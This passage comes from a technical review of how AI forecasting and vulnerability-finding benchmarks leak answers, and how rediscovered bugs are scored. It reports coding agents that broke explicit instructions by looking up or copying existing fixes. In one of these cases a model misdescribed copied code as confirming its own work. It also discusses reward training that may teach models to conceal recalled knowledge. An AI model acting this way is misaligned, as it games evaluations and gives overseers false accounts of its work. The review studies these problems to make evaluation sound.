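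Paleka and colleagues found this problem in existing benchmarks. Halawi and colleagues had used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and at least 3.8% of their dataset had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer. One question was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a forecaster who knew that they had resolved by August 2024.

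These shares alone would not change a score much. If a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.20 deduces the answers to 3.8% of the questions, its average improves by less than 0.01, assuming those questions were of typical difficulty. At 10% of the questions, it improves by 0.02, which could change the order of closely matched systems. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge having no proof that any system gained from these flaws. If all systems exploited them equally, the ranking would stay the same.

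### Questions written after the event

The larger problem arises when evaluators write the questions themselves after the event. Forecasting sites have a limited number of questions, often about whatever their users enjoy betting on. Several research groups have therefore used language models to turn news articles into questions that someone could supposedly have asked before the article appeared. This can produce thousands of questions on almost any subject.

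News articles mostly report things that happened, so the existence of a question is a clue to its answer. Suppose 10,000 events each have a 5% chance of happening, and the program writes a question about half of those that happen, because newspapers cover them, but about only 1% of those that don't.

| | Events | Questions written |
|---|---|---|
| Happened | 500 | 250 |
| Did not happen | 9,500 | 95 |
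| Total | 10,000 | 345 |

The answer to 72% of the 345 questions is "yes". A well-informed forecaster who gives each event its true chance of 5% gets a Brier score of 0.65, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A forecaster who knows nothing about the events but has noticed that the answer is usually "yes" can say 72% every time and score 0.20.

In general, if the program writes a question with probability a when the event happens and b when it doesn't, the odds of a "yes" among its questions are

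(true odds) × a / b.

The existence of the question reveals nothing only when a equals b. Adding questions whose answer is "no" can balance the totals, but the wording may still give the answer away. Paleka and colleagues cite a question that asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October. The rule about verifiable answers does not protect against this kind of leak, since the question's deadline has passed and either answer could be checked.

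The Detroit question comes from a benchmark by Dai and colleagues. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of its questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call this judgement subjective. They also found, without relying on such a judgement, that even weak classifiers reached over 80% accuracy on the benchmark's yes-or-no questions by picking up shortcuts in them. Dai and colleagues had already tried to balance the answers by altering questions slightly so that the opposite answer became true. Paleka and others used the same method in an earlier dataset, so the criticism applies to that dataset too.

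Generating questions from later news articles also leaves some questions out. If a company closes in early 2025, newspapers soon stop writing about it, so a program that works from later articles is unlikely to generate a question about its revenue for the third quarter of that year. That question would have been reasonable in 2024, and the correct answer was zero. The resulting test contains too few failed companies, much as a study of today's investment funds omits those that have closed.

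Questions written before the outcome was known avoid hindsight in their wording. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses old questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The model can read only Reddit posts from before the as-of date, in a fixed archive that avoids the problems of live search engines. Ye and colleagues compare each forecast with the outcome and with the market price on the as-of date, which was a human forecast. They use markets that have resolved, and a market with a distant deadline can resolve early, so the rule about verifiable answers is still necessary. Paleka and colleagues also note that Polymarket concentrates on sport and cryptocurrency prices, and success there may be weak evidence of skill on other subjects.

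If no suitable old questions exist, an evaluator can write new ones using only material from before the as-of date. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) does this to test systems that propose research questions in astronomy. A program without a language model searches older abstracts for pairs that disagree, such as one that reports detecting a substance in an object and another that reports finding none. Later events therefore can't influence which disagreements the program picks. GPT-4.1 is used only to turn each disagreement into a question.

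GPT-4.1 had trained on papers from after the 2020 as-of date, and these might still have influenced how it worded the questions. Later research resolved 39.2% of the questions that GPT-4.1 had worded, about twice the share for a version that used no language model. Clearer phrasing may explain the difference, but so may GPT-4.1's knowledge of what astronomers later discovered.

For many subjects, a fixed list is enough to keep the choice of questions from revealing the answers. An evaluator can ask the same question about the revenue, a year later, of every company that belonged to a stock index on the as-of date. The list then includes the companies that have since closed.

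## Keeping the answer out of reach during the test

A task without hints can still leak its answer if the agent can find the repaired code on its machine or read about the outcome online. Evaluators control the machine and the network, so they can close most of these routes. They have much less control over what the model remembers, and no method tried so far reliably removes that knowledge.

### Repaired code on the machine and on the web

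Benchmarks of documented bugs usually start from a project's Git repository, which stores the project's whole history. If an evaluator only switches the files back to the vulnerable version, the later commits stay on the disk, where an agent can read the fix. The installed packages may contain the fix too, because some projects' test environments include a released version of the project itself. An agent with network access can also look up the patch.

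The software security company Endor Labs found all of these routes in use when it audited its leaderboard of coding agents. The agents write code for real projects and get one score for working code and another for code that also passes security tests. Their instructions forbade recovering an existing fix by any method. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, reports 182 confirmed cases where they did so anyway. In 137 of these, the model had apparently recalled the fix from training, and in six the agent had read a repaired copy in its workspace. Most or all of the others were lookups in the project's history or on the web, and two configurations with older Claude models accounted for 35 of them.

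Compagna takes the rarity of lookups among newer models as a sign that stricter instructions work. The newer models differ in other ways too, so the audit cannot show whether the instructions are the reason. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, still copied a fix from an installed package. After the review, its security score fell from 23.5% to 14.5% with one agent program and from 24.7% to 20.7% with another, partly because the scoring of the security tests was also corrected. The 24.7% would have put Opus 4.8 in first place, but GPT-5.5 kept the lead with 24.0%.

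Removing the fix is more reliable than forbidding the agent to read it. The evaluator can copy the vulnerable version into a new repository as a single snapshot, without later commits, branches or tags. The evaluator should install any packages the project needs before the test, and can then search the whole disk, including packages and caches, for lines that the fix added. During the run, the machine should have no network connection except to the model, and the evaluator should switch off any web search that the model's provider runs on its own servers.

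Reviewers should still read the transcripts afterwards, paying more attention to what the agent did than to how it explained itself. In the installed package case, the agent wrote that the copy confirmed a solution it had already worked out. The transcript contained no earlier draft, and the submitted code matched the copy character for character, including a comment.

With these controls and a clean transcript, an evaluator can certify that the agent did not look the answer up, but recall is harder to rule out. Endor Labs' reviewers recognised it by long comments that matched the original fix, odd phrases, typing errors and CVE identifiers that the task never mentioned. A model that remembered the fix but wrote it in its own words would leave none of these signs, so the count of 137 is probably too low.

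### Search engines that return later pages

A forecaster needs news up to the as-of date, so evaluators can rarely cut off network access unless they supply the documents themselves. Many backtests allow web search but use the search engine's date filter to limit the results to pages from before that date. Zhang and colleagues' experiment showed that later information gets through such a filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens.

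One study took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched Google for each, limiting results to pages from before the question opened. A language model then rated about 100 pages per question for how much they revealed about the answer. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the date limit, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were higher, at 81% and 55%. The model's ratings exactly matched those of human annotators on only 76% of a sample of 134 pages, but most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

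Many pages had changed since publication. For a question about North Korean missile launches before 2024, Google returned a database from 2017 to which its publishers had kept adding launches until 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing new, but a list of related stories beside it included one about a launch in December 2023. Another page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Even an omission can reveal the answer. One question asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, and the search returned a timeline of their conflict up to 2025 that included no war.

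Leakage was more common for older questions because the pages had more time to change. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

To see how much these pages help, El Lahib and colleagues used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, all newer than the forecasting model's training data. Each had at least one page that gave the answer. With only clean pages, the model's Brier score was 0.24, the same as with no pages and barely better than always answering 50%. With only the pages that leaked most, the score was 0.11. The difference overstates the inflation in an ordinary backtest, where a model would have to find a few revealing pages among many others and some questions would have none.

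A correctly dated page can also leak information about later events through its position in the search results. Search engines rank old pages with current software, which may favour pages that became important later. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. One result had a wrong date, but another was an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, which formally elects the US president. The date became strongly associated with American politics only after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous during the Covid-19 pandemic. They strongly suspect that later events caused these rankings but cannot prove it.

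Checking each page for later facts does not catch this kind of leak, because the pages may contain none. The check can also introduce a new error. Suppose a news site wrongly reported in 2023 that a merger was certain to go ahead, then corrected the article after the merger failed. A forecaster in 2023 would have read the original report. The check discards the corrected page, so the backtest omits the misleading report, and the model may look better than it would have in 2023.

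### Frozen archives

A safer source is a frozen archive, a collection of pages saved by the as-of date and unchanged since. A saved page cannot contain information from after its capture, whatever date the page gives. El Lahib and colleagues recommend such archives but did not test any.

An archive does not solve the ranking problem by itself. The forecasting company FutureSearch built a benchmark on pages it had stored before its questions resolved, but it ranked them with live Google search, which its researchers acknowledge may introduce bias. Paleka and colleagues suggest replacing live search with TF-IDF or an older embedding model. TF-IDF scores a page by how often it contains the search words and gives more weight to rare words. An embedding model turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, and it avoids the leak only if its training data end by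 the as-of date. Both methods may find useful pages much less reliably than a modern search engine.

The archive also lacks anything nobody saved. A forecaster working at the time could have followed a link to an obscure local newspaper or checked a figure published that morning. Scores from an archive may therefore understate what the same system could do with the live web. An evaluator who picks relevant pages after learning the outcome reintroduces hindsight, so it is better to use a fixed rule, such as including every article from a given list of newspapers.

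Archives with a fixed set of questions also go out of date. Autocast, a forecasting benchmark with its own collection of dated documents, controls the dates of its evidence well, but newer models have often trained on text from after its questions resolved. A frozen archive and a suitably old ranking method can show that the documents did not leak the answer, but the model may still have learned it in training.

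### Telling the model to ignore later knowledge

The easiest way to try to stop a model from using what it remembers is to instruct it to act as if its training data ended on the as-of date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this with three kinds of question. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on plain facts, such as who was president in a given year, and 70.0% of the time on words whose meanings had changed. It worked only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model whose knowledge supposedly ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020. If it answers 2021, it is using its knowledge of the pandemic that postponed them.

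Most forecasting questions are indirect in this way. Models trained to reason at length did better on indirect questions, with success rates of 70–72% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48–53% for OpenAI's o3. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved the instruction for other models. Their best prompt was usually one that had the model restate its pretended cutoff, then recall relevant facts from before that date, with their years. On indirect questions, this raised the share of correct answers from 39% to 59% for Llama 3.3, from 51% to 66% for GPT-4o and from 62% to 70% for gpt-oss-120b. Simply asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its rate to 25%, perhaps because this brought later facts into the answer.

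These percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o succeeded 14% of the time in the first study and 57% in the second, counting any changed answer as a success. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered correctly without the instruction, which may explain part of the difference. Even with the better prompts, all three models failed on more than a quarter of the indirect questions.

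In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the instruction on forecasting itself. Nine models answered 201 questions that resolved before all of the models' cutoffs and 276 that resolved after them. The models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, possibly because elections and wars get so much coverage.

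Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to leaked knowledge. Human forecasters had found the two groups of questions about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. But DeepSeek-V3.2 had trained on more of that autumn's news, so some of its advantage could come from recency. Recency may also account for part of the 52%, since *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) found gaps of around 0.05 even on questions that no model could have seen.

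The models' written reasoning rarely showed the problem. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning under the instruction, the gap remained, even though more than 98% of the rationales they audited contained no later facts. Later facts appeared slightly less often in reasoning models' rationales than in other models', but the reasoning models' gap was larger (0.097 against 0.067).

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, on the grounds that such ceasefires are rare. It may have reached the forecast that way, or it may have remembered that the war continued and then produced a plausible justification. The rationale would look the same in both cases, so it does not prove that the model made the forecast without recalling the outcome. An instruction can reduce leakage, but it cannot guarantee that a backtest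 is free of it.

### Checking the reasoning claim by claim

Zhang and colleagues call their claim checker TimeSPEC. It works from outside the model, in five steps:

1. The model searches the web with a date filter and drafts a forecast with a rationale.
2. A supervising program built on a language model splits the rationale into single claims and dates each one, searching the web if necessary.
3. If any claim is later than the as-of date, the model runs different searches and writes a new rationale.
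4. The supervisor checks the new claims in the same way.
5. The model makes its final forecast from a prompt that contains only the question and the claims that passed.

TimeSPEC cut the leaked share of the reasoning from 17–19% with date-filtered search to 3–4% on questions newer than the models' training data. Zhang and colleagues also tested it with Qwen3.5-35B on three specialised tasks: ranking companies by their share returns from December 2019 to June 2020, estimating the salaries in new basketball contracts, and predicting US Supreme Court decisions. Each cell in the table gives the score, on a scale of 0 to 1 that differs between tasks, followed by the leaked share of the reasoning.

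| Task | Instruction only | Date-filtered search | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share returns | 0.704 (26.0%) | 0.724 (73.3%) | 0.613 (12.2%) |
| Basketball salaries | 0.635 (58.5%) | 0.889 (61.7%) | 0.695 (12.8%) |
| Court decisions | 0.815 (11.7%) | 0.835 (32.5%) | 0.818 (5.9%) |

Removing leaks lowered scores more on tasks where the model had relied more on leaked information. The score for court decisions hardly changed, because those decisions rest largely on older law and precedent. For salaries, the high score with ordinary search depended heavily on information from after the as-of date, which could include the contracts themselves. TimeSPEC scored well below that but still did better than the instruction alone, because the model could use comparable contracts from before the as-of date. For share returns, where a random ranking would average 0.5, much of the model's apparent skill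 disappeared.

About an eighth of the influential reasoning behind the last result still came from late claims, and the model that made the final ranking still had the pandemic in its training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic. They say that TimeSPEC blocks the leaked knowledge but does not remove it. Apart from errors by the checker, TimeSPEC can certify that the stated evidence was available on the as-of date, but not that this evidence produced the forecast.

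### Training the model to respect the date

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, try to train a model to avoid using information from after the as-of date. They use reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For each practice question, the model writes a group of answers, each with a list of dated claims, some reasoning and a prediction. A verifier counts the claims that are later than the as-of date.

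If any answer in the group contains a late claim, accuracy earns nothing. Each answer instead receives the reward

r = exp(−0.5 × n),

where n is its number of late claims. A clean answer earns 1, an answer with one late claim earns 0.61 and an answer with two earns 0.37. Only when the whole group is clean does the reward depend on accuracy, with deductions for thin evidence or shallow reasoning. If each answer leaks with probability q, a group of G answers is clean with probability (1 − q)^G. At a leak rate of 10%, for example, a group of eight is clean only 43% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on late claims at first and moves on to accuracy as they become rare.

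Zhang and Stadie used the same kinds of task with two Qwen models. The share of late claims fell from 2.1–12.7% with an instruction alone to 0.6–3.7% with TEMPO training. TimeSPEC left fewer late claims than TEMPO in five of six comparisons, but a model trained with TEMPO doesn't need to search or check during the test. Accuracy rose for salaries and court decisions, while for share returns it rose in one model and fell in the other.

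The verifier checks only what the model writes, and the reward may encourage silent recall. A model that remembers an outcome and supports it with old facts gets full marks for clean evidence and accuracy. To address this concern, Zhang and Stadie used control questions whose outcomes came after the training data. Before TEMPO training, the models did no better than chance on the control questions about shares (0.476 and 0.497). After TEMPO training, they scored 0.625 and 0.630 on the test questions. Because both the questions and the training differed, the higher scores could come from easier questions, better reasoning or recall that the models had learned not to mention. Running the trained models on the control questions would help separate these explanations.

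TEMPO also requires access to the model's weights and separate training for each task, so outside evaluators cannot apply it to most commercial models. Even the developer would be testing a modified model and would have to show that the results also hold for the original.

### Models trained only on old text

A model cannot learn the outcome of an event from training data that all predate the event. Several groups have therefore trained models only on text published up to a fixed date. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on web text in order of publication, and saved a version for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024 (*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*). An evaluator could test the 2019 version on questions about 2020. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a similar family of smaller models.

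This method rules out leakage only if the dates in the training collection are right. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM on books and records from 1700 to 1913, with extensive filtering. It still produced correct statements about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals and other serials that the library catalogue had dated by the year the series began, so much later volumes passed the filter.

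Such leaks seem to be rare. In Luo and colleagues' test, TypewriterLM showed knowledge of fewer than 1% of the later events. But even its best version correctly described and dated only 6% of the earlier events, which its training data was supposed to cover, so the test would miss much of what the model had learned. Training a model to follow instructions can also leak later knowledge if the examples come from a modern model, so Luo and colleagues took the text of their example answers from the old documents.

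The larger drawback is that these models are much weaker than the ones evaluators want to test. The 2024 version of Kelly and colleagues' largest model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and language understanding, against 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size. After further training, the Kelly model averaged 31% on a test of following simple instructions, such as length limits. A model this weak is unlikely to find bugs in a large program.

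Part of the weakness may come from the old text itself. Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931, has a "modern twin" built with the same design and amount of computation but trained on recent web pages. According to *Introducing talkie*, the twin did better on average, even after the team allowed for questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The team suspects that poor scans of the old documents and differences in subject matter contributed to the gap.

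A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date can still show how predictable something was from that text. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, call the result a "conservative lower bound" on forecast accuracy. If a current model scores higher, the difference could come from memory or from greater skill.

Dated models also show how well a model can score by guessing. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a calendar quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above or below 2%. A version of He and colleagues' ChronoGPT trained on data up to 2011 reached an AUC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, apparently because its general assumptions about dates and periods happened to fit.

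Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compared seven modern models with versions of ChronoGPT whose training data predated the outcomes. Six of the seven did better, which is good evidence that they had retained some information about past growth from their training data. None of the seven was clearly better than the 2024 version of ChronoGPT, a small model whose training data covered the whole period.

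## Scoring rediscovered bugs: matches, false alarms and repeated runs

Even if nothing has leaked, a score depends on what the evaluator counts as finding the bug. In CyberGym, a program can check this by running the agent's input on the code before and after the fix. A model that reviews code usually writes a report instead, and someone has to compare it with the documented bug. The evaluator must also decide how to treat the model's other reports and how many attempts to allow.

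### What counts as the same bug

Suppose an image library has a documented bug in its function read_header. The function copies a comment from the image file into a fixed-size buffer without checking the comment's length, so a malicious image can overwrite memory. The table shows which of four possible reports would count under different rules.

| Report | Same file | Same function | Same function and type of bug | Same path, cause, condition and impact |
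|---|---|---|---|---|
| write_thumbnail, in the same file, overflows a buffer | Yes | No | No | No |
| read_header never frees some of its memory | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| read_header overflows a buffer if the image's width is negative | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| read_header copies the comment unchecked, so a malicious image can overwrite memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The path is the route through the code to the fault, and the condition is what an attacker must control to trigger it. A developer who acted on the third report would add a check on the width and leave the documented bug in place. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed the wrong line and praised the faulty line as good practice. They tested ten other models on 114 CVEs and the patched versions of the same code,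 and found that 30.3% of the correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning.

Published rules for what counts as a match vary widely. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) accepted any report of the right type of bug, anywhere in the project. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) required the right place in the code. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026), from Airbnb, counted a match if a developer who acted on the reports would have substantially mitigated the known bug. This rule suits a company that mainly wants its bugs fixed, but it leaves the judge to decide how specific the advice must be. In one Airbnb case, private messages could leak through one part of a service, and the model reported missing permission checks in five related parts. This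 counted as a miss, although the reports may well have been correct.

The scoring rule can change which model looks best. Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, tested a system that explores a repository before judging one function in it. The system flagged 80 of 100 vulnerable Python functions with DeepSeek-V3.2 controlling it and 53 with GPT-5.2. When they also required the explanation to identify the right bug type, code, cause and method of attack, both models scored 36.

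Most evaluators use a language model as the judge, because comparing thousands of reports by hand takes too long. In a sample of 50 cases, Sun and Meng's judge agreed with one security researcher 96% of the time and with another 94% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 92% of the time. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, found agreement on 48 of 50 reports, and in both disagreements the judge rejected a true match. The judge used by Lu and colleagues was also wrong more often when it rejected an explanation (9%) than when it accepted one (1.5%). If this pattern holds generally, recall measured with such judges is slightly too low.

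### HoF-Bench as a worked case

*HoF-Bench*, which AISLE published in July 2026, counts a report only if it identifies the same code path or component, root cause, attacker-controlled condition and security impact as the documented CVE. The judge, GPT-5.6 terra, is given the correct answer but not the name of the model that wrote the report. It can also label a report a partial match, which adds nothing to the main score.

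The benchmark's first experiment compared ten small, inexpensive models, five of them open-weight. For each CVE, the model gets the repository and the names of one to seven files to examine. These files total a median of 911 lines per CVE. The model proposes up to five findings, and further rounds of review filter them, as in AISLE's simple scanner. The judge receives only the findings that survive. Each model made four passes over the 95 CVEs with a short security briefing about the code and four without, making 7,600 runs in total.

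The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, rediscovered 65 CVEs (68%) in at least one of its four passes. The weakest, Mistral Small 4, rediscovered 38. The 95% confidence interval for the best result is wide, from 58.5% to 76.9%, because there were so few cases. The programming language made a large difference, as these results with the briefing show.

| Language | CVEs | Median recall of the ten models | CVEs that no model found |
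|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 9 |

A model with the median recall in each language would find 53% of the cases. If the benchmark had 45 JavaScript cases and 24 in C instead, the same model would score 64%. Differences in bug type do not fully explain the gap between languages. For bugs in authentication and permission checks, an average of 8.1 of the ten models found each JavaScript case, compared with 5.8 for PHP and 3.0 for C. AISLE's researchers speculate that the C bugs depend on the program's state across many function calls, so the evidence a model needs is often outside the files it reads.

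They also state the benchmark's limits. The target files come from the known answers, so the score does not show whether a model could find the right file in a whole repository. Every case contains a bug, so the benchmark cannot measure a false-alarm rate. The CVEs are public, and the models may have trained on them. Nobody has checked the judge's verdicts by hand, and the judge comes from the same company as several of the models it assessed. AISLE also built the benchmark from its own discoveries. The 68% is therefore an estimate of recall in preselected files, and memorisation may have raised it.

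### Why recall alone misleads

A model with high recall can still be impractical if most of the code is clean. Suppose a model flags 70% of buggy files and 10% of clean ones. The table shows its results on two invented collections.

| | 10 buggy and 10 clean files | 10 buggy and 990 clean files |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 7 | 7 |
| False alarms | 1 | 99 |
| Precision | 87.5% | 6.6% |

The model is the same in both columns. If b is the share of files with a bug (the base rate), r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

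precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

On the larger collection, perfect recall would raise precision only to 9.2%. For half of the alarms to be correct at 70% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.7%.

Real programs are more like the larger collection. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a bug-finding system that extracted 15,232 functions from OpenSSL. At a false-alarm rate of 10% per function, a model that examined them all would raise about 1,500 false alarms. The system first discards functions that outside input can't reach, which leaves 390, and a language model then cuts these to 49. The same rate would now produce about five false alarms, but the system can no longer find any bug in the functions it discarded. A test that supplies the right file doesn't measure how many false alarms this filtering prevents or how many bugs it discards.

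Scanners also trade recall against precision. In *RealVuln*, Grok 4.20 Reasoning had the highest precision, 92.7%, but found only 26.3% of the vulnerabilities. Kolega.Dev, a specialised scanner, found over 80% with 38.8% precision. *HoF-Bench* describes the *RealVuln* repositories as intentionally vulnerable, so both precision figures would probably be lower on ordinary software.

Li and colleagues tested tools on known bugs and on current software. On 110 known bugs in C and C++, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code had an average recall of 60% and a precision of 32%, but the precision figure counted only warnings that involved files already known to be vulnerable. On 24 current projects and modules, 5,896 of 6,442 sampled warnings (92%) were false. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the second sample also included specialised and conventional scanners, and Codex did most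 of the labelling. The tools also differed greatly. Only 9% of the best tool's warnings on C and C++ code were false.

### Testing the patched version too

An evaluator can check for some false alarms by also giving the model the patched version of the code. Fort's April test did this with one FreeBSD function, and most of the models still reported a flaw. Sun and Meng did it for all 100 of their vulnerabilities, with these results:

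| Model in charge | Both versions judged correctly | Both flagged | Neither flagged | Only the patched version flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42 | 38 | 13 | 7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 34 | 25 | 28 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 23 | 42 | 5 |

Tossing a coin for each version would get 25 pairs right on average. When the same three models saw only the function and could not explore the repository, they got 19 to 26 pairs right, which is no better than chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 42 pairs right but explained only 36 vulnerabilities correctly, so in at least six of those pairs it flagged the vulnerable version for the wrong reason.

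A patched function can still contain other bugs, so the evaluator needs a rule for scoring alarms on it. Sun and Meng count every such alarm as false. Lu and colleagues accept an alarm if the explanation doesn't mention the repaired bug or recognises the fix, but every model still got fewer than 30% of pairs right. Liu and Böhme count an alarm against the model only if it describes the repaired bug, and their tool, CREED, got 33 of 50 pairs right under this rule. Their rule is the clearest test of whether a model can tell that the documented bug is gone, though someone still has to check the remaining alarms separately.

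The pairs need checking, because a commit that fixes a bug often changes other code as well. Liu and Böhme examined 60 functions changed by fixes and discarded ten that did not contain the cause of the vulnerability. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri kept a case for their repository test only if a language model could detect the bug before the fix but not after it.

False-alarm rates from paired tests should not be used to calculate precision for a whole program, because patched code closely resembles the vulnerable code and so probably causes more false alarms than ordinary clean code. To estimate precision in normal use, the evaluator also needs a representative sample of ordinary files and someone to check the reports on them.

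### How many findings someone has to read

*HoF-Bench* merges duplicate findings from a model's four passes, then calculates how many findings a reviewer has to read for each documented bug the model found. The average was 3.4 without the security briefing and 4.1 with it.

Across the ten models, the briefing raised the number of findings from 1,664 to 2,088 but the number of rediscoveries only from 493 to 514, out of a possible 950. That is about 20 additional findings for each additional rediscovery, and the small gain in rediscoveries could be due to chance.

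Liu and Böhme call the same ratio overhead. CREED found 39 of 50 vulnerabilities, with 7.9 findings per vulnerability found. VulTrial, in which several agents debate the findings and discard weak ones, had an overhead of only 3.3 but found 21 vulnerabilities. A reviewer who read only CREED's first two findings for each function would have found 34 vulnerabilities, with an overhead of 2.9. Reporting the overhead at several such limits is more informative than reporting a single average, because few teams will read every finding.

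Overhead is overstated when some of the unmatched findings are real bugs. When Liu and Böhme checked CREED's first finding for each function by hand, 23 of the 50 matched the documented vulnerability and another 14 were real bugs. But all these ratios come from code known to contain a bug. A scan of a whole program also produces findings in clean files, so the number of findings to read per true bug will usually be higher.

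### Success within several attempts

Language models can give different answers to the same task, so evaluators often report success within k attempts, the chance that at least one of k runs finds the bug. If a model has made n runs on a bug and c of them succeeded, the estimate is

success within k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain a success. For a bug found in one of four runs, it is 25% for one attempt, 50% for two, 75% for three and 100% for four. The evaluator then averages over all the bugs.

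In *HoF-Bench*, a single pass found on average 68% of the CVEs that four passes found. (The best model's recall is also 68%, by coincidence.) The other three passes added about 12 to 20 CVEs per model. Of the CVEs a model found at least once, 62% were found in only some of its four passes.

A single run can't show how much repeated runs would help, because that depends on whether the model finds the same bugs each time. Suppose a model finds 30% of bugs in one run. If every bug has the same chance of being found and the runs are independent, four runs should find 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%. If the model always finds the same 30% of bugs and never the rest, four runs will still find only 30%.

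Real results fall between these extremes. With the briefing, 21 of the CVEs in *HoF-Bench* were found by every model and 11 by none. AISLE's researchers also fitted a statistical model that allowed for each scanner's strength and each CVE's difficulty, and runs by the same scanner on the same CVE still tended to succeed or fail together. Evaluators should therefore measure the benefit of repetition directly. They should not treat four passes over 95 bugs as 380 independent cases, because this would make the confidence interval too narrow.

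Different models miss partly different bugs. One pass by each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68 CVEs, compared with 65 for four passes by the best model alone. The gain is small, and the leading models were identified from the same experiment, so a user who had to choose four in advance might find fewer.

Repeated runs also produce more false alarms. Tal and colleagues at the security company Snyk ran five Claude configurations five times each on ten small JavaScript projects and compared the reports with a list from Snyk's own scanner. Of the 158 distinct findings that matched the list, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 unmatched findings appeared only once. Merging the five runs would therefore have added few matches and many unmatched reports. Matches varied much more from run to run in *HoF-Bench*, perhaps because its programs are larger and its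 matching rule is stricter.

Agreement between runs does not prove that a finding is correct. In one of the Snyk projects, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the function printed the query and never sent it to a database. In another project, all 25 runs reported the same type of bug in code that Snyk's scanner had not flagged, and this time they were probably right.

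### Counting the cost of every run

Success within k attempts is most useful when something can pick out the successful run, such as an automatic check for a crash. Without one, a person has to read the findings from every run. The cost of finding a bug therefore includes the failed runs, the automatic review and the human review:

cost per bug = (cost of all runs + cost of reviewing all findings) / number of different bugs found.

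Four passes by GPT-5.6 luna over *HoF-Bench* cost $128, or about $2 for each CVE found. Twelve passes divided among three cheaper models found 70 CVEs for $66, so comparing systems by the number of passes would have missed the cheaper option. If a security engineer costs $100 an hour and needs half an hour to review each finding, reviewing 3.4 to 4.1 findings per CVE would cost $170 to $205 for each CVE, far more than running the model. A system that costs twice as much to run could therefore be cheaper overall if it produced slightly fewer false alarms.

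Running costs matter more for whole projects. Li and colleagues report costs of up to $1,248 for a single project, and the slowest scan took more than three days. In the Snyk test, Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest effort setting cost 5.7 times as much per run as Opus 4.6 at medium effort, but its findings matched the reference list less closely.

Runs that crash or time out belong in the total too. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 19 of the 26 repositories in *RealVuln*, and its score was lower on the stricter measure that counts the failures. Leaving these runs out overstates what a user would get for the money. So does reporting only the cost of the run that found the bug, like the $50 figure for the OpenBSD flaw.

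## Testing whether a model remembers the answers

The dates of a case show only whether a model could have learned the answer in training. Several kinds of test are meant to check whether it did. The table lists them in order of the access they need, from the complete training data down to the model's replies.

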